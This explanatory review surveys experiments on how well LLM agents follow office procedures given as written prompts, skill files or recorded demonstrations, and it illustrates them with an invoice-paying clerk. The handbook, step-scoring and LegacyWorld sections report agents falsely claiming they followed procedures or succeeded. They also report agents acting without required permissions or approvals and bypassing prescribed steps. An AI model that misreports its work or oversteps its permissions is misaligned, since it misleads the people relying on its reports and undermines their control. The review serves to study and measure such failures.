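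Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, compared imitation, gestures and speech in thirty novices. According to Sumers and colleagues, they recorded the sequence of actions as well as the number and quality of the flakes, which comes close to measuring separately how faithfully novices followed the procedure and how good the result was. They suggested that speech helped by conveying particular concepts, such as which surface to strike. A novice who only watches can see where each blow lands but may not realise why that spot is right.

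Sumers and colleagues (2020) proposed starting with demonstrations to convey the general behaviour and then correcting the details in words. Their experiments kept the two methods separate and so did not test this combination. The clerk could try it by recording a few payments, watching what the agent does with the next invoice, and typing the rule it missed.

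## Experiments on what written prompts leave out and what models fill in

In the teaching games, learners knew nothing about the rule until somebody taught them. An LLM already has habits from its training, so it may do what the writer wanted even if the prompt doesn't mention it. To measure how often this happens, researchers can list the requirements for a task, leave some out of the prompt, and check whether the model meets them anyway.

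### Leaving a requirement out

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, did this for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They collected 20 requirements for each task. Some came from developers' published prompts, some from asking a model how an answer could go wrong, and some from errors in the output of smaller models. Three people picked the requirements they considered important, and the researchers kept any that at least one of them picked.

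The researchers tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B with prompts that each stated ten of the 20 requirements for a task and omitted the other ten. They rotated the list so that each requirement appeared in the same number of prompts. A script or a second model then checked the responses against the requirements. In a manually checked sample, the checking models' judgments matched people's 95.6% of the time.

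Models' accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower, on average, when the prompt omitted it. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. The remaining cases include requirements that models met often, but less than 98% of the time.

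The figure for conditional requirements matters most here because procedures depend on conditions. The clerk's rules about large invoices and disputed suppliers are conditional, and so is stopping a payment when the bank details have changed. A missing condition is also hard to notice in a trial on a few ordinary invoices. Yang and colleagues chose requirements that many developers would plausibly share, so models would probably do worse on conditions specific to the clerk's office.

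Developers seem to be poor at choosing which requirements to write down, since models met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts even when the test prompt left them out.

Relying on a model's defaults is also risky because updates can change them. Across successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. An agent that happens to pay invoices in order of due date could stop doing so after an update, even if the clerk changed nothing.

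These results come from single responses by models that are now several generations old. None of the tasks required a model to take a series of actions, so the results don't measure how often an agent would fill in a missing step.

### How newer models fill the gaps

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to that question. It put 12 models in a simulated cockpit and gave them emergencies in two types of light aircraft. The models could read the instruments and operate the controls, but they received neither a checklist nor the emergency procedures from the pilot's handbook, so they had to supply the whole procedure from general knowledge.

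A run succeeded only if the model reached every goal without breaking a safety rule. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs, and the next best in 59.4%. In two thirds of failed runs, the model achieved the critical goals but left some other required setting wrong. Models also omitted steps they had carried out in other runs of the same task. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of the tasks.

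Some mistakes recurred across models because an action that made sense for aircraft in general conflicted with the handbook for the specific aircraft involved. Similarly, an agent in the clerk's office might apply a common approval limit of 10,000 euros instead of the office's own limit of 5,000.

Running an agent several times may not expose the gaps in a prompt, because every run may fill a gap the same way. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, a paper from July 2026, tested this on programming tasks. Removing information from the task descriptions made the models' programs 2.79 times as inconsistent on average. But in one set of short exercises, for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the incomplete descriptions, all ten programs a model wrote behaved the same way, often following the wrong reading of the description. Similarly, ten copies of the clerk's agent might all pay invoices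 in the order they appear on the screen, even if the prompt didn't specify an order.

Agents don't reliably point out what a prompt leaves out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined three agents that search for information and write reports. When a question was incomplete, the agents could return a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, usually without indicating that anything was missing.

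### Instructions written for people

A codebook tells human annotators how to sort texts into categories. Since annotators may not know the subject, it explains background that someone writing a quick prompt would probably skip. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) tested whether codebooks also work as prompts, using three from experimental economics. One separates promises from empty talk, and the other two grade a player's message by how many steps of strategic reasoning it reveals.

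The researchers removed material that only mattered in the laboratory, such as greetings and payment details, and left the rest almost unchanged. With these prompts of 1,000 to 1,500 words, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 397B and a smaller version of each agreed with the human annotators on 82% to 88% of items.

Other prompts contained shorter definitions or left out the context, theory or examples. Detail mattered more for strategic reasoning, a technical concept that seldom appears in training data, than for promises, which models already recognise. Changes to formatting and wording had no consistent effect, and longer reasoning did not reliably make up for missing content. The clerk's rules are more like the strategic-reasoning categories, because the model can learn them only from the document.

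The agreement figures cover only items that two annotators had classified the same way, which excludes many of the cases where the codebook was unclear. Each item also required one label, so the experiment didn't test whether models can follow a sequence of steps.

Company procedures do list steps in order, but they assume much background knowledge. In *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) quote a clinic's instructions for registering patients, which tell staff at two separate points to verify the insurance without explaining how, or why they should do it twice. For their benchmark, they had a model draft industrial procedures, data and tools, which experts checked. They then added ambiguities, irrelevant details and redundant tools to make the procedures more realistic. The first two agent designs they tried completed 27% and 48% of the tasks.

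*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) rewrote these procedures to be more explicit. Inserting words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD" made almost no difference on its own. The full rewrite also named the exact tool for each step, gave thresholds for decisions and covered exceptional cases. It raised the success rate of DeepSeek V3.2 from 61% to 83% across 12 business domains. Some of that gain may come from correcting mistakes in the procedures, since several were revised after pilot runs that included test tasks. For the clerk, the equivalent change would be to replace "check the supplier's bank details" with "open the payment history, compare the account number with the one on the invoice, and stop if they differ or if there is no earlier payment".

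### What skill files add

The skill files that agents load for particular tasks can include scripts and reference documents as well as instructions. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 87 tasks to test 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, with and without suitable skill files. The tasks come from 400 submissions by 142 contributors and include office work, finance, science and software engineering. An automated test checks whether each result is correct.

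The researchers tried to keep answers out of the files. A file had to explain how to handle a class of problems, and its author had to write it independently of the benchmark. The researchers rejected files that contained expected outputs or commands from the reference solution. The task instructions didn't mention the files, so the agent had to find the right one itself.

Skill files raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Natural science gained 28.8 points, office work 12.6 and software engineering 11.6, which fits the idea that written procedures help most where the model has learned least from training.

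The average probably overstates the benefit of a typical skill file, because the researchers rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. The files were also carefully chosen for each task, whereas *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that an agent in ordinary use has to choose from whatever files are installed. Since *SkillsBench* scores only the result, a pass doesn't show that the agent followed the file. Some of the most useful files contained scripts that the agent could simply run. The benchmark's tasks have also changed between versions, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that this makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

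On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues had the agent write its own skill files first and then solve the task using only those files. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no files. Some agents never opened the files they had written, some diverted effort from the task to writing the files, and some files contained errors stated with confidence.

Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, got a better result from procedures written by models. The procedures were hierarchical task networks, which break a job into ordered subtasks and those into smaller ones. Networks written by models improved performance overall, though less than those written by people. The different outcome may be due to how the agents received the procedures. Hsiao and colleagues' software took the agent through the network and checked each subtask before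 moving on, so the agent couldn't overlook the procedure.

### When longer instructions do worse

Writing down every requirement can make models less likely to follow each one. When Yang and colleagues stated one requirement at a time, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but models met others less often for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's accuracy on "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3%.

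Such losses add up in a procedure, where breaking a single rule can make the whole run fail. If an agent followed each of 19 rules 98.7% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all of them in 78% of runs. At 85% per rule, it would do so in about 5%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but many runs can still fail when the average compliance per rule is high.

Yang and colleagues also used an algorithm to search for the best subset of requirements to state. The algorithm left out many requirements that models met by default, which shortened the prompts by 41% to 45% and raised average accuracy by 3.8%. But a model update can change those defaults, so the researchers recommend continuing to test the omitted requirements.

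Newer models still have trouble with long instructions. In *SkillsBench*, compact and standard-length skill files raised pass rates by 19.0 and 21.5 points, but comprehensive ones raised them by only 0.7. Tasks with four or more files gained less than tasks with one to three, though they may have been harder. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skill files lowered the pass rate. In the cases the researchers examined, the file prescribed an unnecessarily complex method, replaced a better one, or directed the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. The researchers blame files that present one correct method without specifying when it applies or including a simpler alternative.

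Less information can occasionally help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) analyses 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 got a programming problem wrong with the original description but right with a degraded one.

In the codebook study, the two larger models used the full text well, but the smaller ones did not benefit significantly and sometimes did worse. Together, these results suggest that extra text is worth including when it contains information the model couldn't otherwise have had, such as the clerk's four rules. An explanation of how to open an invoice adds no such information.

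### Following a company handbook

Office manuals can't always be short. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents 65 office tasks set in fictional companies. Each task was governed by a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, while the requests were short, with a median of 53 words. Experts wrote ten handbooks based on real policies, and the researchers changed the limits, responsibilities and other rules for each task so that an agent couldn't rely on a version it had seen before.

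In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark, a program checks the final state of the files, emails, calendars and other records against 824 criteria, an average of about 13 per task. Of these, 28% check that the agent did not do something the handbook forbids. An agent must meet every criterion to pass. In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of trials. By November, the benchmark page listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 52.3%. Allowing one unmet criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9% to about 46%, but the researchers note that the unmet criterion was often a control such as an approval.

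In a finance task similar to the clerk's, the handbook required a manager's approval for certain items over 5,000 dollars, but a junior analyst had approved their own item of 7,500 dollars. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had approved the item, then confused the analyst with the finance controller and cleared it. In a medical task, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request that relied on a laboratory result one day past its limit. The model had not opened the result, yet it reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Nearly every failed run ended with a similar assurance, so an agent's own report is poor evidence that it followed the procedure.

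In these cases, the agent broke a rule that was in the document. A long document also makes it easier to miss an exception, and *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) notes that the mistake may not show until several steps later. Models also have difficulty following stated conditions outside long handbooks. GPT-6 Astra has the best score, 70.8%, on Surge AI's test of instructions that depend on each other or apply only in some circumstances.

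Panavas and colleagues examine only the final state, so they would miss a skipped bank check on a legitimate invoice unless the office required a written record of each check.

### Scoring the steps

A scorer needs the log of the agent's actions to detect a skipped check. Schabert and Peters derive three measures from the log. Process adherence is the share of runs in which the agent called at least half of the tools that the procedure required. Grounded success is the share of runs that met this standard and gave the right answer. Path consistency is the share of the runs meeting the standard that used the most common sequence of tools.

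In tests of four models on 13 of the SOP-Bench domains, 2.1% to 4.5% of trials reached the correct answer while bypassing the prescribed procedure. In an extreme case, a domain where the agent has to verify a business, such runs produced between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers. With DeepSeek V3.2, more explicit instructions increased the share of correct answers that bypassed the procedure from 0.3% to 5.1%, because the model could infer answers from the stated rules without calling the tools.

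Counting an agent as adherent when it uses at least half of the required tools is a loose standard. If the clerk's procedure required four tools and the agent used all of them except the payment history, the agent would score 75% and count as adherent. The measure also does not account for order, so an agent could pay first and check afterwards.

*SIGIL* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of applicable instructions that the agent satisfied, including their order and conditions. A model, GPT-5, judges each instruction. *AgentLTL* (2026) instead writes the requirements in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about what happens when, and a program checks them against the log. In a notation of this kind, the clerk's bank check could read:

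for every invoice i: ¬pay(i) W check(i)

Here ¬ means "not" and W means "unless and until", so the agent must not pay an invoice before checking its bank details. In the benchmark for *AgentLTL*, most violations concerned the order of steps. Unlike exact matching, rules like this one don't penalise harmless deviations. Yuan and colleagues used the same approach in the cockpit, accepting any order of actions that broke no constraint.

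*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates 47 real cases in which an advocate helped a patient obtain care. An agent may, for example, have to find out who pays for a walker and order it, after getting the patient's permission. As the agent takes each action, the benchmark checks whether it has the necessary permission and evidence, and whether the action is prohibited. A strict pass requires the right outcome with no violations.

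| Model | Right outcome | Strict pass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 48.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3% | 49.6% |

Claude Opus 5 clearly leads on outcomes but not on strict passes. Across 14 models, 254 of the 921 runs with the right outcome (28%) broke the procedure, most often because the agent lacked a permission.

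*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". Estimates of how common it is depend heavily on what counts as a violation. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of the 58 runs (83%) in which the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect outcome score contained at least one violation. But the most common violation across that model's runs was sending text to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which few users would mind. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) put agents under pressure, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and found that those that still completed their tasks often followed the rules much less closely.

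The agents in *BABA-Bench* received general guidance but not the specific permission rules, so some of their violations came from filling those gaps badly. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, one model's strict pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and the other's from 44.0% to 97.2%. The models could therefore follow a correct procedure when given one. But a route worked out for one case is much easier to follow than a handbook, where the agent has to find the rules that apply, and the clerk's prompt would have to work for invoices that nobody has seen yet.

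### Giving out one step at a time

Software can also hold back the next step until the agent reports that it has finished the current one. Schabert and Peters compared this with putting the whole procedure in the prompt, using the same text for both. Holding back steps raised process adherence from 76–95%, depending on the model, to 95–99%. The increase is partly due to the design, since the agent can't reach a later instruction without reporting on the earlier one. When the researchers required every expected tool instead of half, adherence fell for two of the four models.

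The smallest model's grounded success rose by 6.5 points, but the larger models' overall accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.7 points. An agent that sees only one step can't use later instructions to understand the current one or to correct a mistake in the procedure. If the clerk had put the rule about disputes after the instruction to pay, an agent with the full text might notice the problem in time, while an agent working step by step would see the rule only after paying.

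## Experiments on what models take from demonstrations

An agent working from a recording, like one working from an incomplete prompt, can mistakenly fill a gap with a habit from its training. Many sign-off rules fit a single recorded payment, and the recording doesn't determine which one the model will adopt. Researchers first studied this choice with labelled sentences, which are much simpler than recordings but leave no doubt about which rules fit.

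### Which rule a model picks

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) used sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", each labelled X or Y. The label might depend on whether the sentence mentioned an animal or whether it mentioned an outdoor place, and a pair of examples, one with each label, fitted both rules. When the instruction named the right feature, people classified a new sentence correctly every time in five of the six tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close, and the other models did poorly.

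When the instruction left the feature out, people and models mostly had to guess. On a negation task, however, people still got every answer right, perhaps because the word "not" stood out to them, while the models showed no such preference. Someone recording a demonstration may likewise assume that the important detail is obvious, even though the model has no particular tendency to pick it out.

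Tamkin and colleagues also tested whether up to 20 examples could replace an informative instruction. Text-davinci-002 did significantly better than people on this test. But every model failed to use all the information in the examples, doing considerably worse than an ideal learner, which answers correctly as soon as only one rule still fits.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which rule models follow when the examples fit more than one. One prompt contained 16 reviews, with positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. The researchers then asked the models to label a positive restaurant review, which would get 1 under a rule about sentiment and 0 under a rule about topic. GPT-3 models were strongly biased toward sentiment over topic, and were also biased toward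 it over features such as length and punctuation.

The researchers then tried to move models towards the less usual feature. Averaged across several kinds of text, text-davinci-002 followed that feature in 30.5% of the cases where the two features implied different labels. Replacing half of the examples with ones whose labels fitted only the less usual feature raised this to 51.6%, about the rate expected if the model favoured neither. An instruction naming the feature raised it to 54.7%. Adding a sentence after each example to explain its label worked best, at 64.3%.

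These models date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But the pattern matters for office rules that differ from common practice. If a model's default is to seek approval based only on the amount, a recording in which the manager approves a small invoice with changed bank details may not change that. The clerk would probably do better to explain during the recording why the manager has to see the invoice.

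### Examples and instructions inside a model

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked at whether small Llama models convert demonstrations and written instructions into the same internal form. If a model did this with every specification, it would matter little whether the clerk showed a task or described it, as long as both contained the same information.

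They used about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. A prompt can convey this task with examples ("Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago") or with an instruction ("Map a country to its capital city"). The researchers wanted to know which attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, were responsible for the model's understanding of the task. For examples, the method works as follows:

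1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples and record each head's average output.
2. Shuffle the answers, so that the examples no longer convey the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its recorded average. Measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes.
4. Repeat this for every head, take the 20 with the largest effect and add up their averages.

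The sum is called a function vector. Adding it to the model's internal activity can make the model perform the task without examples. To find the corresponding vector for instructions, Davidson and colleagues replaced the shuffled examples with text irrelevant to the task.

Only seven of the 20 attention heads for examples were also among the 20 for instructions in the models with 3 billion parameters, and only four in those with 8 billion. In most of the models, adding both the example and instruction vectors worked better than adding either alone. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from adding a larger vector rather than from extra information.

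This modestly supports the common advice to supply both instructions and examples. It applies less to the tools that turn a recording into a skill file, because the agent receives written instructions either way.

### Examples that don't contain the procedure

Examples can help an agent even when they show a different task. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email, payments and shopping. A task counted as solved if the agent made all the required changes and no others. The examples were mostly the agent's own successful runs on 141 other tasks, so they contained program code and its results instead of a person's clicks.

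| Example in the prompt | Tasks solved | All three variants of a task solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 15.2% |
| One fixed example, written by hand | 50.6% | 30.4% |
| One successful run, chosen at random | 58.9% | 37.5% |
| The run with the most similar task description | 64.0% | 44.6% |
| Two runs, chosen to cover the task together | 65.8% | 53.6% |

Showing the agent a randomly chosen run produced 24 of the 31 points gained by showing it the best pair. The random run seldom contained the procedure for the task at hand, so it presumably helped because any successful run shows how to find and use the apps' functions. Examples also improved results on harder tasks with apps that none of the examples covered. A higher success rate after a demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned the demonstrated procedure, since it may only have learned how the software works.

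Similar examples helped further, especially with solving every variant of a task. But choosing them by task description would not work well for the clerk, because "pay the next invoice" is the same description whether or not the supplier is in dispute. Gupta and colleagues also tried adding short excerpts from earlier runs at each step, choosing excerpts whose reasoning resembled the agent's latest thought. This generally helped, though less than whole runs did, and added very little overhead. For the clerk's task, an excerpt about the manager's approval could appear once the agent's reasoning mentioned that an invoice was for 7,000 euros.

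### Flat and grouped logs

A recording of a person doing a task isn't in the format an agent would produce, so somebody has to decide how to present it. Earlier systems such as *ALLOY* each used a single format, which made it impossible to separate the effect of the format from that of the content. Xing and colleagues kept the actions the same and varied only the format, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 85 Google Slides tasks.

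The agent received either no log or one of four versions. The plainest was a flat list of numbered actions. Another version added a label to each action to mark what type it was. A third grouped the actions under named subgoals. The fullest version also stated what should be true before and after each group and marked the values that might change. For the task of making a title bold and setting it to 36 points, a grouped log looks roughly like this:

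```
Select the title                 [PROCESS]
  1. click   title box
  2. press   Ctrl+A
Make it bold                     [PROCESS]
  3. press   Ctrl+B
Change the font size             [INPUT]
  4. click   size menu
  5. press   Ctrl+A
  6. type    36
  7. press   Enter
```

Forty-three of the tasks had vague descriptions, such as "make this slide look more professional". The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as passed if at least two runs succeeded.

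| What the agent received | Vague tasks passed | Gained compared with no log | Lost compared with no log |
|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 76.7% | | |
| Flat log | 86.0% | 6 | 2 |
| Flat log with type labels | 86.0% | 6 | 2 |
| Grouped log | 90.7% | 6 | 0 |
| Grouped log with conditions and marked values | 90.7% | 6 | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from having a log, whatever its form. All four versions improved the agent's results on the same six tasks, including duplicating a slide and changing its title. With the flat log, the agent did worse on two tasks that it had passed in all three runs without a log. One was making a slide look professional. The other was making a title and subtitle consistent, which the agent failed every time because the flat log mixed the steps for the two and the agent confused them.

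All of the difference between flat and grouped logs comes from these two tasks. If the format made no difference, two tasks that changed would both do better with the same format half the time by chance. The gap is even smaller across individual runs, where 110 of 129 succeeded with the flat log and 113 with the fullest version. Xing and colleagues have reasonable evidence that a grouped log is better than no log (p = 0.03), but not that it is better than a flat one.

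The paper's main example is also inconclusive. To add contact information to slide 3, the person opened a menu search and entered a short sequence of keys. The paper reports that the agent succeeded with the grouped log because it kept this sequence together, and that the agent sometimes got the sequence wrong with the flat log. In the results table, though, the agent passed this task in all three runs with the flat log too.

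Grouping takes little effort and seems sensible, so a tool may as well do it. For the clerk's log, correct group names would probably matter more than the grouping itself.

The test accepted any reasonable result on the vague tasks. For example, the title and subtitle only had to share a font size and weight, and the agent could choose any size and weight. An agent could therefore pass while ignoring the style in the demonstration, so these tasks don't measure whether it can pick up a person's preferences, such as what they mean by "professional".

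The other 42 tasks had precise descriptions, and logs did not raise the overall pass rate, which was between 85.7% and 88.1% depending on the format. With each kind of log, three tasks passed that had failed without logs, and three or four failed that had passed.

### Steps that nobody performed

A tool has to work out from the recording what the person did before it can group or label anything. In *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on this as part of a system called ECLAIR. People recorded themselves doing 30 tasks on two web platforms, one for software projects and one for online shops. GPT-4 then wrote a procedure for each task, and a person compared it with one written by hand. The procedures written by hand averaged 8.7 steps.

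Given only a description of the task, GPT-4 wrote 3.58 wrong steps per procedure. Adding screenshots from the recording reduced this to 1.05, and adding a log of clicks and keystrokes reduced it to 0.57. The log barely reduced omitted steps, from 0.67 to 0.63 per procedure. It mainly kept the model from inventing actions to connect one screenshot to the next.

In a separate test, a written procedure still raised the share of tasks GPT-4 completed from 17% to 40%. With the procedure, the model usually chose the right next action but often couldn't find the right button on the page.

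Many of the same researchers then built *WONDERBREAD* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024), a much larger collection with 2,928 recordings of 598 tasks. GPT-4's procedures contained 88% of the steps in the hand-written version, but 20% of the steps GPT-4 wrote did not match any in that version. This was the best result among three models, and it again required both screenshots and a log.

Many of the invented steps sounded reasonable. In one case the model added a step for going to the shop's administration page, although the recording started on that page. An agent that follows this step loses a few seconds. An invented step in the clerk's procedure could do more damage, for instance if the model added "mark the invoice as approved" because other companies do that before paying. A clerk who skims the finished skill might not notice, since the step would look normal.

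The same study also tested whether GPT-4 could judge if a recording achieved its goal and if it followed a written procedure exactly. The researchers made incorrect examples by cutting recordings short, skipping parts or changing the order. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.90 for judging the goal but only 0.27 for judging the steps. Newer models are much better at reading screens, but anyone who uses a model to check that an agent kept to a procedure should test it on wrong steps as well as wrong results.

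### Skills written from 350 recordings

*Work2Skill* (2026) is a larger and more recent test of skills written from recordings. People recorded 350 successful demonstrations on a computer, 64 of them for personal and office tasks from the benchmark MyPCBench, such as booking a table, and 286 for more general desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified. Each recording included video, still images, and mouse and keyboard events. Where possible, it also had the names of the buttons and fields the person used, taken from the accessibility information that programs provide for screen readers.

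An agent then wrote a skill file from each recording. It could look up any part of the recording while drafting the file and check it again before revising. The agent that later carried out the task received the skill file but not the recording.

The researchers compared these skills against no guidance and against text from two earlier systems. ShowUI-Aloha supplied a plain list of the recorded steps, and Demo2Tutorial supplied a tutorial with its pictures removed. Because the researchers reduced both to text, the comparison doesn't show how well the complete systems would perform.

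On the demonstrated tasks, the skills raised all four models' average scores compared with no guidance, by 4.7 to 10.5 points out of 100 on MyPCBench and by 3.1 to 7.5 on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 improved most, and the share of MyPCBench tasks where it earned full marks rose from 23% to 48%. The plain step list was less reliable, and on OSWorld-Verified all four models scored lower with it than with no guidance.

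An agent that repeats a task it has just seen may not have learned anything general. The researchers therefore changed the details of the 64 MyPCBench tasks and tested the original skills on the new versions:

| Average score on changed tasks | No guidance | Step list | Tutorial | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.5 | 75.5 | 73.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.3 | 82.7 | 81.4 | 87.2 |
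| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 42.9 | 41.2 | 46.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.8 | 32.0 | 30.7 | 36.3 |

The gains are about as large as on the original tasks, so the skills did carry over to new cases within the same app, though it is less clear which parts of them helped. Some changes were small, such as a different destination and seat for a flight. Others required a different procedure. For instance, one original task was to move an unfinished tax return forward to the review step, while the changed version was to look up details of an earlier return without altering anything. A skill for the original task is unlikely to have included the steps for the new one, but it might have described where to find things in the app. Part of the benefit may come from familiarity with the software, as with the random examples in AppWorld.

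How much a skill helps also depends on which model wrote it. On the original MyPCBench tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 85.3 with its own skills, 75.8 with skills written by the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and 74.7 without any. Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better with GPT-5.5's skills than with its own.

In further tests with GPT-5.5, the researchers withheld parts of the recordings from the agent that wrote the skills. Without the still images, the average score dropped by 10.6 points, back to the level of no guidance, even though the agent could still watch the video. Removing the keyboard and mouse logs, along with the markings they added to the images, caused the largest drop in the share of full marks, 21.9 points. Skills written from video alone did worse than skills written from a list of actions that named the buttons and fields. It therefore seems more important for a recording tool to save the names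 of what the user clicked than to save more video.

One task shows what a skill adds. The user wants a table for ten at a restaurant called Cotogna, with a note for the staff. Before confirming, the agent should look at three other restaurants as fallbacks and save the top two as favourites. With either the step list or the tutorial, GPT-5.5 booked the table but didn't finish the work on the alternatives, and scored 55 out of 100. With the skill file, it scored 100. The file told the agent to re-enter the date and party size if the search form had reset, not to count Cotogna as an alternative, and to confirm the booking last.

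The warning about the search form is something a recording can teach. The other two points follow from the user's request, which the agent that wrote the skill had also read. Some of the improvement may therefore come from turning the request into a careful checklist, which requires no recording. The researchers did not test skills written from the request alone, which would have measured this. However, the entire average gain disappeared without still images, which suggests that a checklist based on the request isn't enough.

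MyPCBench comes closer to measuring how faithfully an agent follows a procedure than the tests of finished slides do. Its scoring for the restaurant task gives credit for opening each alternative's page and for checking that the favourites are still there after a refresh. But the user also asked the agent to save the favourites before confirming the booking, and none of the eight listed items requires that order, so an agent that confirmed first could still score 100.

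### When copied details do harm

A demonstration can make an agent perform worse, most clearly in two of the precisely described slide tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 passed both in all three runs without a log, and failed both in all three runs with each kind of log. The logs contained coordinates or colours that didn't match the task, and the agent evidently used them anyway. Neither grouping the steps nor marking the values that might change helped.

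Copying a detail from a demonstration does harm when the new case needs a different one. Screen coordinates nearly always need to change, because they depend on window size or list length. Names, dates and reference numbers usually do too. An agent that followed the clerk's log literally would type "INV-20817" as the reference for every payment. Whether a colour should be copied depends on the recording, since it may be incidental or the company's official shade.

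*Work2Skill* uses written rules to control which details of a recording go into a skill. The agent that writes the skill must remove coordinates, times and file locations, and describe a button by its name or role. It must replace one-off values with a reference to the task, such as "the requested party size", but keep formulas, thresholds, quantities and the order of steps. The agent that later uses the skill also receives a warning not to assume that recorded values still apply.

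These rules are sensible, but to apply them the model has to identify which values belong to the procedure. In the experiments, the user's request usually made that clear. The 1,840 euros in the clerk's recording is a one-off value. If the clerk had instead recorded an invoice of exactly 5,000 euros being paid without approval, the model could not identify that number as the office's limit. Replacing every number would lose the limit, but the model couldn't keep them all without producing absurd rules.

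The same problem affects actions. *Work2Skill* instructs the agent to leave out retries and idle actions unless they show how to recover from an error. This rule could remove the clerk's bank check, as could a filter that keeps only lasting changes, because the check might look like idle browsing. A model that knows about invoice fraud might recognise it as a check, particularly if a still image shows the two account numbers.

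## Direct comparisons of written and demonstrated specifications

The skills in *Work2Skill* helped agents more than no guidance did. But a clerk deciding whether to record themselves making a payment or spend half an hour writing about it needs to know how a recording compares with a good written prompt. Two studies from 2026 come close to testing this, and their results conflict. Both gave the agent text rather than a raw recording. Experts put their knowledge into words for one version, and a model wrote the other from examples of what experts did.

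### Expert-written steps and steps from a video

*LegacyWorld* covers 28 tasks in Windows software, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's database, setting up payroll and exporting a report. Each task had two prompts. The researchers wrote one as step-by-step instructions, with help from people who knew the software. For the other, an expert recorded a single correct run and Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the video into steps. Six agents attempted every task once with each prompt.

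The researchers classified each run by whether the agent reported success and whether it left the system in an acceptable state. For an invoice of 1,840 euros, the four classes would look like this:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Valid success | The agent reports that it paid the invoice, and the payment is correct |
| Invalid success | The agent reports that it paid the invoice, but it paid 1,480 euros |
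| Valid failure | The agent stops without paying and changes nothing |
| Invalid failure | The agent gives up after overwriting the supplier's account number |

An invalid success is harder to correct than a valid failure because somebody has to notice the error before the clerk can do the job. In one run, an agent reported that it had added a patient and returned a plausible record, but it had saved the wrong insurance number in the database.

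The next table gives the number of runs in each class, first with the expert prompts and then with the video prompts. It combines the two invalid classes.

| Agent | Valid successes | Valid failures | Invalid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 → 14 | 3 → 11 | 3 → 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 → 15 | 2 → 8 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 → 13 | 4 → 11 | 4 → 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 → 7 | 6 → 11 | 10 → 10 |
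| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 → 3 | 24 → 25 | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 → 1 | 27 → 27 | 0 → 0 |

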